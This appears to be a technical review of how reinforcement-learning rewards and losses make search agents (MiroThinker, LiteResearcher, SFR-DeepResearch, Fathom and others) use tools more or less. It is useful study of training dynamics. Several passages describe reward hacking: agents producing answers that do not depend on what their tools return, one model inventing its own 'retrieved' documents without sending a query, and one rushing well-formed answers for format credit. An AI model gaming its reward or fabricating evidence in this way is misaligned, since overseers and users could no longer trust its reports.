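MiroMind trained its agent in three stages. The model first learned to imitate recorded rollouts by other models through supervised fine-tuning, then learned from pairs of correct and incorrect rollouts, and finally was trained with live tools using GRPO. On four hard benchmarks, the 30B agent used its tools considerably more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points higher on average. The middle stage may explain part of the difference.

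*MiroThinker* claims "up to 600 tool calls per task", but 600 is the limit on turns in its tests, not an average. That many calls fit in the context because the software keeps only the five most recent tool results.

The developers also removed some failed rollouts before each update, including those that stopped early without much exploration and those that kept repeating an action. Under GRPO, training on these failures would have made both early stopping and repetition less likely. Less early stopping would have lengthened rollouts, while less repetition would have shortened them, so the net effect of the removal on tool use is unclear.

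Moonshot AI's agent averages 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 URLs per task. It can explore about nine URLs per step because its search tool works in parallel. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. The step count is for the finished agent, so we can't infer from it how many steps the agent took before training.

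It is still informative, because the reward favored short rollouts. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i receives r × γ^(T − i), where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step receives the full reward and earlier steps receive less. If γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 0.63 in a correct rollout of 10 steps and 0.32 in one of 23 steps, so the longer search would be worth starting only if it made a correct answer about twice as likely. If γ were 0.99, a correct answer would have to be only about 14% more likely.

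A wrong answer earns nothing however quickly the agent gives it, so the discount does not stop an agent from searching for a long time on a question it would otherwise get wrong, but it does discourage steps that don't improve the answer. An agent that averages 23 steps under such a reward is probably using most of them to improve its answers, unless γ was very close to 1.

The number of steps also depends on the software, as it did for Nong and colleagues' agents. Without a way to discard old documents, a rollout could fill the model's context within 10 iterations. In an early comparison, Moonshot AI found that a model trained with such a mechanism used 30% more iterations and performed better.

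### Questions that demand searching

The developers chose or wrote training questions that were hard to answer without a lot of searching. For part of their training data, Gao and colleagues started with 304,000 public question-answer pairs. They trained a model on these and had it attempt each question 16 times. They then removed every question that the model never got right, got right at least half the time, or could answer with no more than one search turn. About 16,000 questions (5%) remained.

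Gao and colleagues also had a language model make simple questions harder. One of the original questions asks when Michael P. Hein was born. The model replaced his name with facts about him, then made some of the details vaguer. The final version asks for the birth date of the New York county head who let "a historic mountain railway" keep running between Kingston and Hurley at the time of the 2016 House elections. One search could answer the original question, but to answer the new one, the agent probably has to identify the railway and the official before it can look up the date. They discarded any modified question that QwQ-32B could answer without tools.

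MiroMind's program also makes facts vaguer, changing "March 15, 2023" to "in the spring of the 2020s" and "Paris" to "a European capital". Moonshot AI designed some of its tasks so that an agent without the right tool would fail or take much longer.

With such questions, growth in searching is what we would expect if searching simply fits the task, though the other explanations predict it too.

### Whether the extra calls helped

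Gao and colleagues tested directly whether longer searches helped. They gave the trained 32B agent questions from three benchmarks, GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch and Frames, and forced it to use tools for a minimum number of turns. As they raised the minimum, its average accuracy improved.

The agent was therefore stopping too early on at least some of these questions when left to itself. We would expect the opposite if its main fault were searching more than the task needs. However, an average can hide many questions on which the extra turns were useless, and all three benchmarks are hard, so the gain may not extend to easier questions. Each extra turn also gives the model another chance to reason, so new information may not account for the whole gain.

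*MiroThinker* reports that after reinforcement learning the agent called tools more often than the fine-tuned version did, and that some of its calls were redundant or contributed very little. These wasted calls are consistent with the gain in accuracy, since GRPO reinforces every call in a successful rollout, useful or not.

It can be hard to say which calls are useless. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the agent must find an animal that features in the work of two researchers and in a 2021 article. It finds the correct answer, mice, then spends several more turns checking its earlier conclusions. By the usual definition, this may count as over-searching. But another agent, which did not have this training, made many tool calls on the same question, reached a wrong conclusion and never corrected it. A habit of checking would prevent some errors of this kind, though it would waste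 calls on questions where the agent was already right.

MiroThinker's written reasoning also became longer and more repetitive, so whatever lengthened its rollouts was not specific to tools. When Nong and colleagues trained LexiHorizon with the larger of two context sizes, its tool calls rose gradually and then leveled off, but the finished agent wrote 38% fewer tokens per question than the model it started from (6,124 against 9,947). If the loss simply favored long outputs, we would expect the writing to have grown too. The bonus for tool calls in that run is a more plausible cause of some of the increase in tool calls.

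### Runs from 2026 and their starting points

Many agents trained in 2026 already searched heavily when reinforcement learning began. The agent in *SciLENS* (2026), which gathers and synthesizes scientific evidence, started at about 48 tool calls per task. The number dipped briefly, then peaked at nearly 58 during the 1,200-step run, a rise of about a fifth. The reward combined several criteria, including how well the evidence supported the text, so searching could raise it in ways other than making the answer correct.

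*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar dip and rise in tool use when the agent was rewarded for finding and citing the necessary evidence. Tool use ended lower when the reward depended only on the answer.

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scored each step of a rollout separately. A language model works backwards from the correct answer to a list of clues that a good search should find. Every step then gets a base score of 1.0, plus 0.8 for finding or verifying a clue, with other additions and deductions. Agents trained on these scores took more turns than agents trained with standard GRPO. They also answered 37.3% of the questions correctly on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, compared with 33.5% for the GRPO agents. The developers selected 800 of the 1,000 training questions because those questions took at least 100 turns, and set the limit at 200 turns.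 Because verifying a clue earns points, the scoring itself partly rewards longer searches.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions that involve images, raised its turn limit from 25 to 50 and then to 75. Tool use initially went up each time, but *Long-MDR* also made the training questions harder, so the higher limit is not the only possible cause.

Agents that search little at the start of training have more room to increase their searching. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), which also works with images, compares two agents between training steps 10 and 100. The agent that went straight into reinforcement learning rose from 3.4 to 4.2 reasoning rounds, while the agent that had first imitated recorded examples went from 5.6 to 5.4. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), tool use fell during the first stage of a single run and rose during the second, after the training data and sampling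 settings changed.

*PRIOR* (2026) examines the starting point more systematically, for tool calls in general. Its developers fine-tuned a model on examples with few, a medium number or many tool calls, and then gave all three versions the same reinforcement learning. The versions finished with about the same training accuracy but used tools very differently:

| Fine-tuning examples | Calls per tool-using rollout, early | Calls per tool-using rollout, later |
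|---|---|---|
| Few calls | About 1.1 | About 1.1 |
| Medium | About 2.4 | About 1.6 |
| Many calls | About 4 | Between 2.3 and 3.5 |

These averages leave out rollouts with no tool calls. The version that started with few calls came to use tools in more of its rollouts, about 75% by the end, but it still averaged only about one call in those rollouts.

Outcome rewards therefore did not bring the three versions to the same number of calls. The medium and high versions made fewer calls after training, which suggests that training removed some unhelpful ones, but the order of the three versions stayed the same. A model's final count can partly reflect the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning began. For instance, MiroThinker learned from recorded rollouts by other models, so if it makes many calls, imitation may be part of the reason.

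### What training curves leave open

In most of these runs accuracy and searching rose together, but during training the agent also learns to write better queries, read results more carefully and give its answer in the expected form. Any of these could raise accuracy while the number of searches rose for another reason.

Comparing rollouts from the same point in training does not solve the problem. At every step that *Long-MDR* plots, incorrect rollouts used more tool calls on average than correct ones. Question difficulty is a likelier explanation than harm from searching, since hard questions can lead to both long searches and wrong answers. Forcing the same agent to search for longer on the same questions, as Gao and colleagues did, gives much better evidence because it keeps difficulty fixed.

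The mix of questions can also change during a run. Gao and colleagues drop a question from an update if all its rollouts earn the same reward. As the agent improves, it answers more of the easy questions correctly in every rollout, so the remaining questions are harder on average. If easy questions take 3 calls and hard ones take 20, reducing the share of easy questions from 50% to 10% raises the average from 11.5 calls to 18.3, even though the agent's behavior on each question hasn't changed. This would affect a published curve only if the developers computed it after dropping questions. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the agent repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 BrowseComp questions.

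Most of the curves also come from a single training run per setting. Reinforcement learning depends on random sampling, and small early differences can grow because the model trains on its own rollouts. Some of Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs collapsed after many steps, and they then went back to the last stable version. The error margins in *MiroThinker* come from testing a trained model several times, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ. We do not know whether another run of the 32B ASearcher agent would have reached a maximum of 25, 40 or 60 calls.

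The biggest gap in the evidence on whether these agents have a general tendency to gather information is the lack of easy questions. Most of these developers removed them because they teach an agent little about searching. *SimpleSearch-VL* reports that its trained agent uses different numbers of rounds on different benchmarks, which suggests some adjustment to the task. But an agent could search less on an easier benchmark and still search more than it needs to. It would be more useful to record, throughout training, how much the agent searches on a fixed set of questions that the model could already answer reliably without tools. If searching rose on hard questions but stayed near zero on that set, such a tendency would be an unlikely explanation for the rise.

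## Training runs in which searching fell

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent search less. This is unsurprising when developers penalize each search, but in several runs from 2026 tool use fell with no such penalty. In most of these runs, the agent became more accurate at the same time.

### Loops that disappeared

The agent in *LiteResearcher* is a 4-billion-parameter model that first learned by imitating about 68,000 rollouts from Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger search agent from Alibaba. After this stage, in many of its failed rollouts, it kept sending the same query or opening the same page until it ran out of room. The developers then trained it with GRPO on a local copy of about 32 million web pages, using only an outcome reward, with no penalty for length or repetition.

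Over 420 training steps, the average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70. The average number of turns fell from about 30 to 24, and the average length fell from about 18,000 to 12,000 tokens. The share of rollouts that hit the length limit fell from 28% to 2%. A rollout that loops until it hits the limit never gives an answer, so it gets no reward. If any other rollout in its group succeeds, GRPO makes the looping text less likely.

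Most of the fall in length probably came from the agent learning not to get stuck. The limit in the first stage of training was 32,000 tokens. If 28% of rollouts reached it, those that finished must have averaged about 12,600 tokens for the overall average to be 18,000. By the end, those that finished averaged about 11,600 tokens, only slightly fewer.

In the full two-stage run, tool calls fell sharply until step 220 and then rose. (The 420-step record may come from a different run, since the first stage of this one was only 220 steps long.) At step 220, the developers raised the turn limit from 40 to 60, the length limit from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, and the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random. They also added new kinds of questions, and kept only those that the current model got right between one and seven times out of eight. Any of these changes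 could have caused the rise, though the length limit seems unlikely to have caused it alone if only 2% of rollouts were still reaching it.

The agent's behavior probably changed, because page visits also rose on GAIA, a fixed benchmark outside the training data. The rise in the training average alone wouldn't show this, since harder questions would raise it even if the agent behaved the same way. The agent also began to put more queries into each search call, so queries grew more than calls did.

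### Fewer calls per correct answer

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, started from Tongyi DeepResearch itself and adapted it to medical questions in Chinese. They had several strong models attempt each training question and kept the shortest correct rollout for their agent to imitate. They also filtered out rollouts with repetitive queries. Even after this, reinforcement learning reduced the number of tool calls on both the Chinese and the English version of BrowseComp:

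| Benchmark | Stage | Calls per correct answer | Finished within the limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Before reinforcement learning | 28.09 | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Chinese | After | 24.01 | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| English | Before reinforcement learning | 40.03 | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| English | After | 37.12 | 63.5% | 47.0% |

These counts cover only correct answers, so the fall does not come from the agent giving up sooner on questions it would have got wrong. However, the set of questions it answered correctly changed during training. If the newly answered questions were harder than the others, they would have raised the later average, and searching on the other questions would have fallen by more than the table shows.

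Rewarding an agent for finishing can also shorten its rollouts. In a separate run, Lin and colleagues gave credit for a well-formed answer even when it was wrong, and the model learned to rush an answer before its context filled up. Its formatting improved steadily while its accuracy fluctuated. In the main run a wrong answer earned nothing, so stopping early was rewarded only if the answer was right.

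*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) reports a similar fall in a multi-agent system, in which one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model plans sub-tasks and other copies carry them out. With prompting alone, the system averaged 65.5 tool calls per question on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. After GRPO with a pure outcome reward, it averaged 59.6, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 46%. Calls also fell on two other benchmarks, from 35.5 to 33.0 and from 32.0 to 30.1. The figures after training are averages over three training runs, so they are less likely to be flukes than most results in this field.

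The software records which sub-tasks fed into the final answer. Before training, the system ran 12.2 sub-tasks per question, and about 25% of them went unused in the answer. After training, it ran 11.3, and the unused share was about 21%. Unused sub-tasks therefore account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 drop. The reward did not single them out, since every sub-task in a rollout shared the same outcome. Perhaps plans with fewer unused sub-tasks led to correct answers more often.

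Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a reward that gave only half credit to unused sub-tasks and penalized badly formed plans. Its calls fell further, to 56.3, but that reward directly discourages waste, so the version with a pure outcome reward is better evidence of the effect of rewarding correct answers.

The training lasted only 21 updates, though, and the fall might have reversed in a longer run, as it did for SciLENS.

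An agent can also come to search less for reasons other than reinforcement learning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that the small version of the MiroMind team's new agent performed 16.7% better than its 30-billion-parameter predecessor, version 1.5, with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. On Humanity's Last Exam, it used 61.6% fewer. The team credits a new stage early in training that teaches the model to plan, reason and summarize better at each step. Because the comparison is between two finished agents, it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered tool use in either. But the newer agent improved while using its tools less, which complicates the claim in *MiroThinker* that research ability improves as tool use becomes more frequent and deeper. The team now argues that long rollouts can accumulate errors.

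### Different queries and total queries

Whether searching rises or falls can depend on whether researchers count repeated queries. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five agents from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 45,000 questions, with a limit of 32 turns. Two of them, AutoRefine and ReSeek, write a comment on their progress at every turn. The new method, SARL, has the model review its whole rollout after it answers. If the model judges the search incomplete, it searches more. The reward favors reviews that end in a correct answer and discourages repeated reviews. The finished agent works without these reviews.

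During training, the number of different queries per question rose past six for SARL but declined for AutoRefine and ReSeek. The total number of searches by the finished agents gives another picture:

| Agent | Searches, HotpotQA | Searches, GAIA | Average accuracy, ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 34.2% |
| ASearcher | 3.6 | 5.8 | 34.5% |
| AutoRefine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 26.0% |
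| ReSeek | 8.8 | 21.9 | 30.8% |
| SARL | 7.9 | 11.3 | 42.9% |

ReSeek searched more than any other agent, although its number of different queries had declined. The total is the number of different queries plus the number of repeats, so the two counts can move in opposite directions. For example, an agent could go from ten searches with six different queries to sixteen searches with four. The total can also fall while the number of different queries rises, if an agent cuts its repeats and replaces only some of them with new queries. We can't calculate ReSeek's exact share of repeats, because the two counts come from different sets of questions and possibly from different points in training.

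When an agent searches a fixed collection, repeating a query returns nothing new. The number of different queries is therefore a better measure of how much the agent gathers than the total number, though even a reworded query may return pages the agent has already seen.

AutoRefine almost stopped searching and got every question wrong on the hardest benchmark, so its fall in searching was not a gain in efficiency. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to a known failure of GRPO in which correct and incorrect responses both become less likely, until the model stops producing long rollouts. SARL's rise in searching came partly from the terms it added to the outcome reward. A version that reviewed its rollouts but lacked those terms made fewer than half as many different queries late in training.

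### Whether the starting point explains the direction

How much a model searches before reinforcement learning might explain both the rises and the falls. A model that has imitated long rollouts starts with many search calls, and training can remove the wasteful ones. A model that starts with almost no searching has few calls to remove, so any large change in its count would be an increase.

| Agent | At the start | Later |
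|---|---|---|
| PRIOR, few calls | 1.1 calls | 1.1 |
| SimpleSearch-VL, no imitation | 3.4 rounds | 4.2 |
| PRIOR, many calls | About 4 calls | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| SimpleSearch-VL, after imitation | 5.6 rounds | 5.4 |
| QuarkMedSearch, Chinese | 28 calls | 24 |
| LiteResearcher, 420-step record | 30 turns | 24 |
| QuarkMedSearch, English | 40 calls | 37 |
| SciLENS | 48 calls | 58 at its peak |
| DAGent | 65.5 calls | 59.6 |

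Most of these cases fit this pattern, as do Search-R1 and ReSearch, which started from base models that had not been trained to search and whose search counts rose. The two SimpleSearch-VL agents are a particularly useful comparison because they differ mainly in whether their training began with imitating examples.

A high starting number of calls does not always lead to a fall, or a low one to a rise. SciLENS began at 48 calls and rose by a fifth, and the first MiroThinker agent used its tools considerably more after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The PRIOR agent that had imitated examples with few calls stayed at about one call in the rollouts where it used tools. GRPO can reinforce a second search only if the model sometimes makes one, and a model that has learned to stop after one call may rarely make another.

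The explanation is also wrong about where the waste comes from, at least for LiteResearcher. The rollouts its agent imitated averaged only 8.7 turns, and the developers had removed any that repeated the same call more than three times, but the agent began reinforcement learning at about 30 turns. Harder questions or a different way of counting turns may explain part of the gap, but the agent seems to have produced the loops itself. DAGent had not imitated any rollouts, and its high count came from software that splits each question into many sub-tasks.

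A better predictor may be how often long rollouts fail because they run out of context. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of LiteResearcher's rollouts hit the length limit, and the QuarkMedSearch agent failed to finish 42% of the English questions. These agents weren't penalized for searching, but their context was limited, so a rollout that reached an answer sooner was more likely to earn a reward. MiroThinker had much more room because its software deletes old results, and its developers had discarded failed rollouts that looped. That could be why its tool use rose, even though the simple explanation implies a fall from its starting point. The runs differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A fairer test would be to train one model twice from the same starting point, once with a small context and once with a large one.

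In QuarkMedSearch and in DAGent's outcome-only version, tool calls fell while accuracy rose. This counts against the idea that outcome rewards produce a strong drive to search for its own sake. If they did, tool use should rise from any starting point, or at least stay high, as long as searching isn't penalized and the agent has room for more calls. The agent should also keep making calls that no longer help. However, pressure to finish within the limits could have masked a weak drive.

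LiteResearcher's first stage is weaker evidence because an agent that wanted information, and not the act of searching, would also have reason to stop looping. DAGent's unused sub-tasks are more informative. They gathered material that the answer didn't use, and training reduced them without targeting them. About a fifth of the sub-tasks were still unused after training, but many of those may have been sensible leads that came to nothing.

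## Experiments that change the reward or the training loss

To find out what makes searching rise or fall, several teams have trained the same model twice, changing only one part of the reward or the loss. The most informative of these comparisons is in *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025), which changed a single term in the advantage. With the new term, tool use rose moderately and scores improved, but without it, tool use rose fast and scores fell.

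### Dividing by the number of steps

Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce started from three open models that could already reason at length: Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. Their agents could search the live web, open pages and run Python code. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team also trained the agents to write reports, which a language model graded on factuality, citations and other criteria, so some of the reward may have indirectly favored searching.

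Their advantage is the GRPO formula with one extra term, T_i, the number of steps in rollout i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) × T_i)

A step is one response from the model, usually with a tool call. Every step in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the loss counts each step separately. Suppose a question has four rollouts, two with 5 steps and two with 40, and one rollout of each length succeeds. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so before the division the advantage is +1 for the successful rollouts and −1 for the failed ones.

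| Rollout | Steps | Per step, undivided | Whole rollout, undivided | Per step, divided | Whole rollout, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 5 | +1 | +5 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Short, wrong | 5 | −1 | −5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Long, correct | 40 | +1 | +40 | +0.025 | +1 |
| Long, wrong | 40 | −1 | −40 | −0.025 | −1 |

Without the division, the long rollouts supply 80 of the 90 steps and so have 89% of the weight in the update. With it, all four rollouts have equal weight.

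Nguyen and colleagues trained the 8B agent with and without the division. Without it, tool use rose rapidly while both the training reward and the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell. In the rollouts, the agent made the same call over and over. With the division, tool use grew more slowly, training was more stable and the score improved.

They argue that long rollouts dominate the loss because they contribute more steps to each batch. Training then reinforces long rollouts, which become more common even when they fail and are heavily penalized.

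This explanation seems incomplete. A long failure has a lot of weight in the undivided loss, but the weight is negative, so it should make such rollouts less likely. In the example, the +40 and −40 cancel. Long rollouts should become more common only if they succeed more often than short ones, and then the reward should rise too. Unequal weighting explains why training might become erratic, since a chance success or failure in one 40-step rollout counts as much as those in eight 5-step rollouts, but it doesn't explain why the errors led to more calls rather than fewer.

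A filter could be the missing part of the explanation. Before each update, Nguyen and colleagues discard rollouts that were cut off or ended in a badly formed answer. If the long failure in the example had been cut off, nothing would offset the +40 from the long success. With the division, that success would count for only +1. An agent trained with the filter but without the division could drift quickly toward long rollouts while more and more of them failed. This is a guess, but it would fit both the rise in calls and the fall in reward.

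The experiment shows that the division prevented the collapse in the 8B agent, but it did not test the explanation. The team could have done so by measuring how much of the loss came from long failures, or by removing those failures and leaving the formula unchanged. The division also makes every advantage smaller, and smaller updates might have stabilized the training by themselves, though most optimizers partly compensate for this. Dividing every advantage by the same constant would have tested whether smaller updates were enough.

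Whatever the cause, the runaway agent's repeated calls brought in no new information, because the software stored the result of each call and returned the stored copy when the agent made the same call again. An agent with a tendency to acquire information should have varied its queries.

Runaway repetition can also occur without any tool calls. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Search-R1's prompt, which tells the model to reason between special markers before it acts. During training, the model began to write empty or repetitive reasoning blocks and eventually stopped producing valid searches. The repeated calls in the Salesforce run may be the same kind of breakdown.

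### Calls before and after training

With the division in place, all three Salesforce models made moderately more tool calls on Humanity's Last Exam after reinforcement learning than before. The 8B agent's score rose from 9.9% to 13.2%, and the 32B agent's from 13.9% to 16.2%.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. The trained gpt-oss-20b agent made up to ten times as many calls as the agents built on QwQ and Qwen3, which answered many questions by reasoning alone. Even before reinforcement learning, it made more calls than they did. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-family models had mostly learned to solve problems in a single turn. Most of the gap probably came from earlier training, so comparing only the finished agents could overstate the effect of reinforcement learning.

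Reinforcement learning also led the two Qwen-family agents to write longer responses at each step, while the gpt-oss-20b agent wrote shorter ones even as it made more calls. So for that agent, at least, the additional calls were not a side effect of longer writing.

### Repeated calls in a second agent

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, describe the same failure, citing the Salesforce experiment. They write that when the reward depends only on correctness, an agent first learns to use its tools, then its tool use rises sharply while its scores fall. They call this reward hacking, which normally means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend, and say the reward gives the agent no reason to be efficient or to vary its calls. But the training reward fell in the Salesforce run, so repeating calls was not a successful way to earn it. The lack of a penalty explains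 why wasteful calls could continue, but not why they increased.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions that required live search, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a modified version called RAPO. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good format. The GRPO agent's rollouts grew to about 9,000 tokens and filled up with redundant calls. The RAPO agent's rollouts were about 5,000 tokens long, and it was more accurate on all four benchmarks, averaging 51.0% against the GRPO agent's 47.8%.

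The GRPO formula they give averages the loss over the length of each rollout, so long and short rollouts have equal total weight, as they do with Salesforce's division by length. The rollouts still grew without a matching gain in accuracy, so unequal weighting can't be the only cause of redundant calls.

RAPO makes three changes. It drops questions the model already answers correctly at least 90% of the time. It strengthens the update when few groups contain both good and bad rollouts. If every rollout for a question fails, it replaces one of them with a stored success from earlier in training. Singh and colleagues credit the stored successes with limiting length, but they tested the three changes together, so we can't tell which curbed the redundant calls.

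A second stage of training replaced the reward. A language model labels each call as new or redundant. Checking a fact against one further page doesn't count as redundant, but checks after that do. A correct answer receives 1 minus the share of redundant calls, with a minimum of 0.5. A wrong answer can receive up to 0.2 for new searches and up to 0.2 for new page visits. The amount for searches reaches its maximum when new searches outnumber redundant ones by 8, and the amount for page visits reaches its maximum when new visits outnumber redundant ones by 16. Good formatting still adds 0.1.

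This reward discourages repetition, but it also encourages the agent to gather more. If all the rollouts for a hard question fail, the ones that found the most new material now get positive advantages. Starting from the same first-stage agent, Singh and colleagues trained one version with this reward and another with the original one:

| Second-stage reward | Average tokens | Average accuracy, four benchmarks |
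|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 5,500 | 52.8% |
| With credit for new searches and page visits | 14,500 | 56.8% |

Most of the growth in this stage therefore came from the new reward, not from rewarding correct answers. The longer rollouts were also more accurate, so at least some of the extra searching was useful. However, Singh and colleagues note that reusing stored successes keeps the agent close to predictable rollouts and makes longer ones harder to learn, and they think this held back the version with the original reward.

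### The same reward with a different algorithm

The training algorithm can change how much an agent searches even when the reward stays the same. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE, rewarding only exact matches. REINFORCE is an older method that works directly from the reward, without GRPO's group average or PPO's predictions of the reward. They tested the agents on questions that need one fact and on questions that combine several:

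| Algorithm | Searches, one fact | Accuracy | Searches, several facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 52.0% | 1.68 | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 51.2% | 1.84 | 35.5% |
| PPO | 1.96 | 52.0% | 1.98 | 34.8% |

The PPO agent searched about twice regardless of the question. On questions about one fact, the second search did not make it more accurate than the REINFORCE agent. Xu and colleagues think that PPO's predictions are poor when the only reward comes at the end, and so fail to discourage redundant searches, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the rise in searching in Search-R1, which mostly used PPO, may have come from PPO itself.

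The other two agents searched once when the question needed one fact and more often when it needed several, even though exact match does not penalize a second search. A general tendency to gather information should have raised their search counts on the one-fact questions too. These counts are small, however, and when Xu and colleagues trained a 3B model, it always searched exactly once, whichever algorithm they used.

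Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, also compared two algorithms, training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and with Reinforce++, a later relative of REINFORCE. The GRPO agent searched more often and wrote longer responses, but the two agents received similar rewards during training and had almost the same average accuracy on three benchmarks (59.0% and 58.9%). The GRPO agent was more accurate on the one benchmark that was unlike its training data and less accurate on the other two, so the additional searches may have helped in some cases.

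### Rewards for making a search

Some developers reward searching directly. Song and colleagues do so only in their first training stage, which uses just 350 questions. In that stage, a rollout earns 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for correct format, regardless of the answer. In the second stage, which uses about 8,100 questions, they drop the search reward and score the answer by word overlap.

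A second search earns nothing extra in the first stage, so this reward can take an agent from no searches to one but can't directly explain later growth from one to several. It can still be necessary for an agent to learn to search at all. When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage with the Llama model, the model never learned to search and answered every question from memory.

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, reports a similar problem in a 7B model specialized for reasoning. Early in training, the model rarely produced a working search, so it had few to learn from. It learned slowly with PPO, and its training collapsed with GRPO.

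*ReZero* (2025) goes further and rewards each repeated search attempt, provided that the rollout goes on to produce a final answer. Lin and colleagues give the reward for N retries as 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N − 1). If γ were 0.5, the reward would be 1 for one retry, 1.5 for two and 1.75 for three, so each retry adds less than the one before. Lin and colleagues also list a bonus for extra search calls in another agent, DeepDiver.

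The *ReZero* agent's accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the retry reward, compared with 25.00% for an agent trained without it. The gap is large, but the peak of a noisy curve tends to overstate accuracy, and the test may have been small, since 15 correct answers out of 32 would give 46.88%. The retry reward also gives the agent a reason to search again even when its first search has found the answer.

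Rewarding calls also doesn't guarantee that the agent uses what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) defines "tool-call hacking" as an agent earning high rewards for correct format and answers while its reasoning and actions don't depend on what its tools return. Song and colleagues found a cruder version, in which the model wrote its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query, and changed the format rules to prevent it.

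### Rewards for finding the answer

Developers can reward an agent for retrieving a passage that contains the correct answer. Jin and colleagues tried this by adding 0.1 to the reward when the agent's final answer was wrong but the correct answer appeared in the retrieved text. The reward did not depend on the number of searches.

Jin and colleagues tested the bonus on two model sizes with two algorithms. Average accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 4.9 percentage points in three of the four cases and rose by 0.3 points in the fourth. Larger bonuses lowered accuracy more. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, because finding the right passage usually leads to a correct answer.

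Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Outcome Reward* that the outcome reward is not enough. They trained Qwen2.5 models with exact match as the only reward and looked for three faults in the rollouts: not searching at all, repeating a query, and sending an invalid one. The 3B agent had at least one fault in 23.36% of its rollouts. It answered correctly in 19.78% of those rollouts and 52.04% of the others, although hard questions may cause both repeated queries and wrong answers.

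The DeSA method rewards searching and answering in separate training stages. In the first stage, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. In the second, it earns 1 only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

| 3B agent | Exact match only | DeSA, after first stage | DeSA, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with faulty searching | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
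| Correct answer in retrieved text | 59.50% | 62.55% | 64.50% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

The second stage rewarded only the outcome, and faulty searching fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues say that the agent's searching went from somewhat exhaustive to more precise. So the outcome reward did not make this agent search wastefully once it had learned to search well. When the agent was trained on exact match alone, many of the faults remained, but one of them was searching too little.

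The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to, because their setups differed. Jin and colleagues used base models and a small bonus that applied only to wrong answers, while Wang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. Rewarding retrieval seems to help most when it comes first and then stops. Wang and colleagues' average accuracy was 36.3% with two stages, 35.0% with both rewards combined at equal weight in a single stage, and 33.6% with exact match alone.

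When the first stage continued past about 50 steps, the share of correct answers dropped abruptly, while the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer kept rising. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to producing an agent that gathers information for its own sake, but the agent was being rewarded for gathering. When Wang and colleagues switched to the outcome reward after the drop, the agent recovered, though it took much longer than an agent they had switched earlier.

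### Exact match and partial credit

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared three outcome rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters nine times, using three random seeds for each reward. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed answer.

With one seed, training ran for a full pass through the data. The F1 agent's tool calls per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and those of the agent with the minimum for format fell by a similar amount. The exact-match agent's calls fell and then rose back to 6.2, close to where they had started.

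Jayadas and colleagues explain the difference by the limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout. An agent that reaches the limit never gives an answer and receives no reward. F1 gives some reward for a partly correct answer, so the agent clearly benefits from finishing, whereas exact match gives a wrong answer the same reward as no answer. By the end of training, the agents trained with F1 reached the limit in about 1% of rollouts, compared with 10% to 36% for those trained with exact match. This evidence is correlational because the team did not vary the limit.

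Exact match also gave the small model little to learn from, because fewer than 5% of its answers were exact matches at the start of training. With five rollouts per question, at least 78% of groups would then contain no correct answer and give GRPO no training signal. The number of calls may have stayed high partly because the original model already made many calls and training was too weak to change that.

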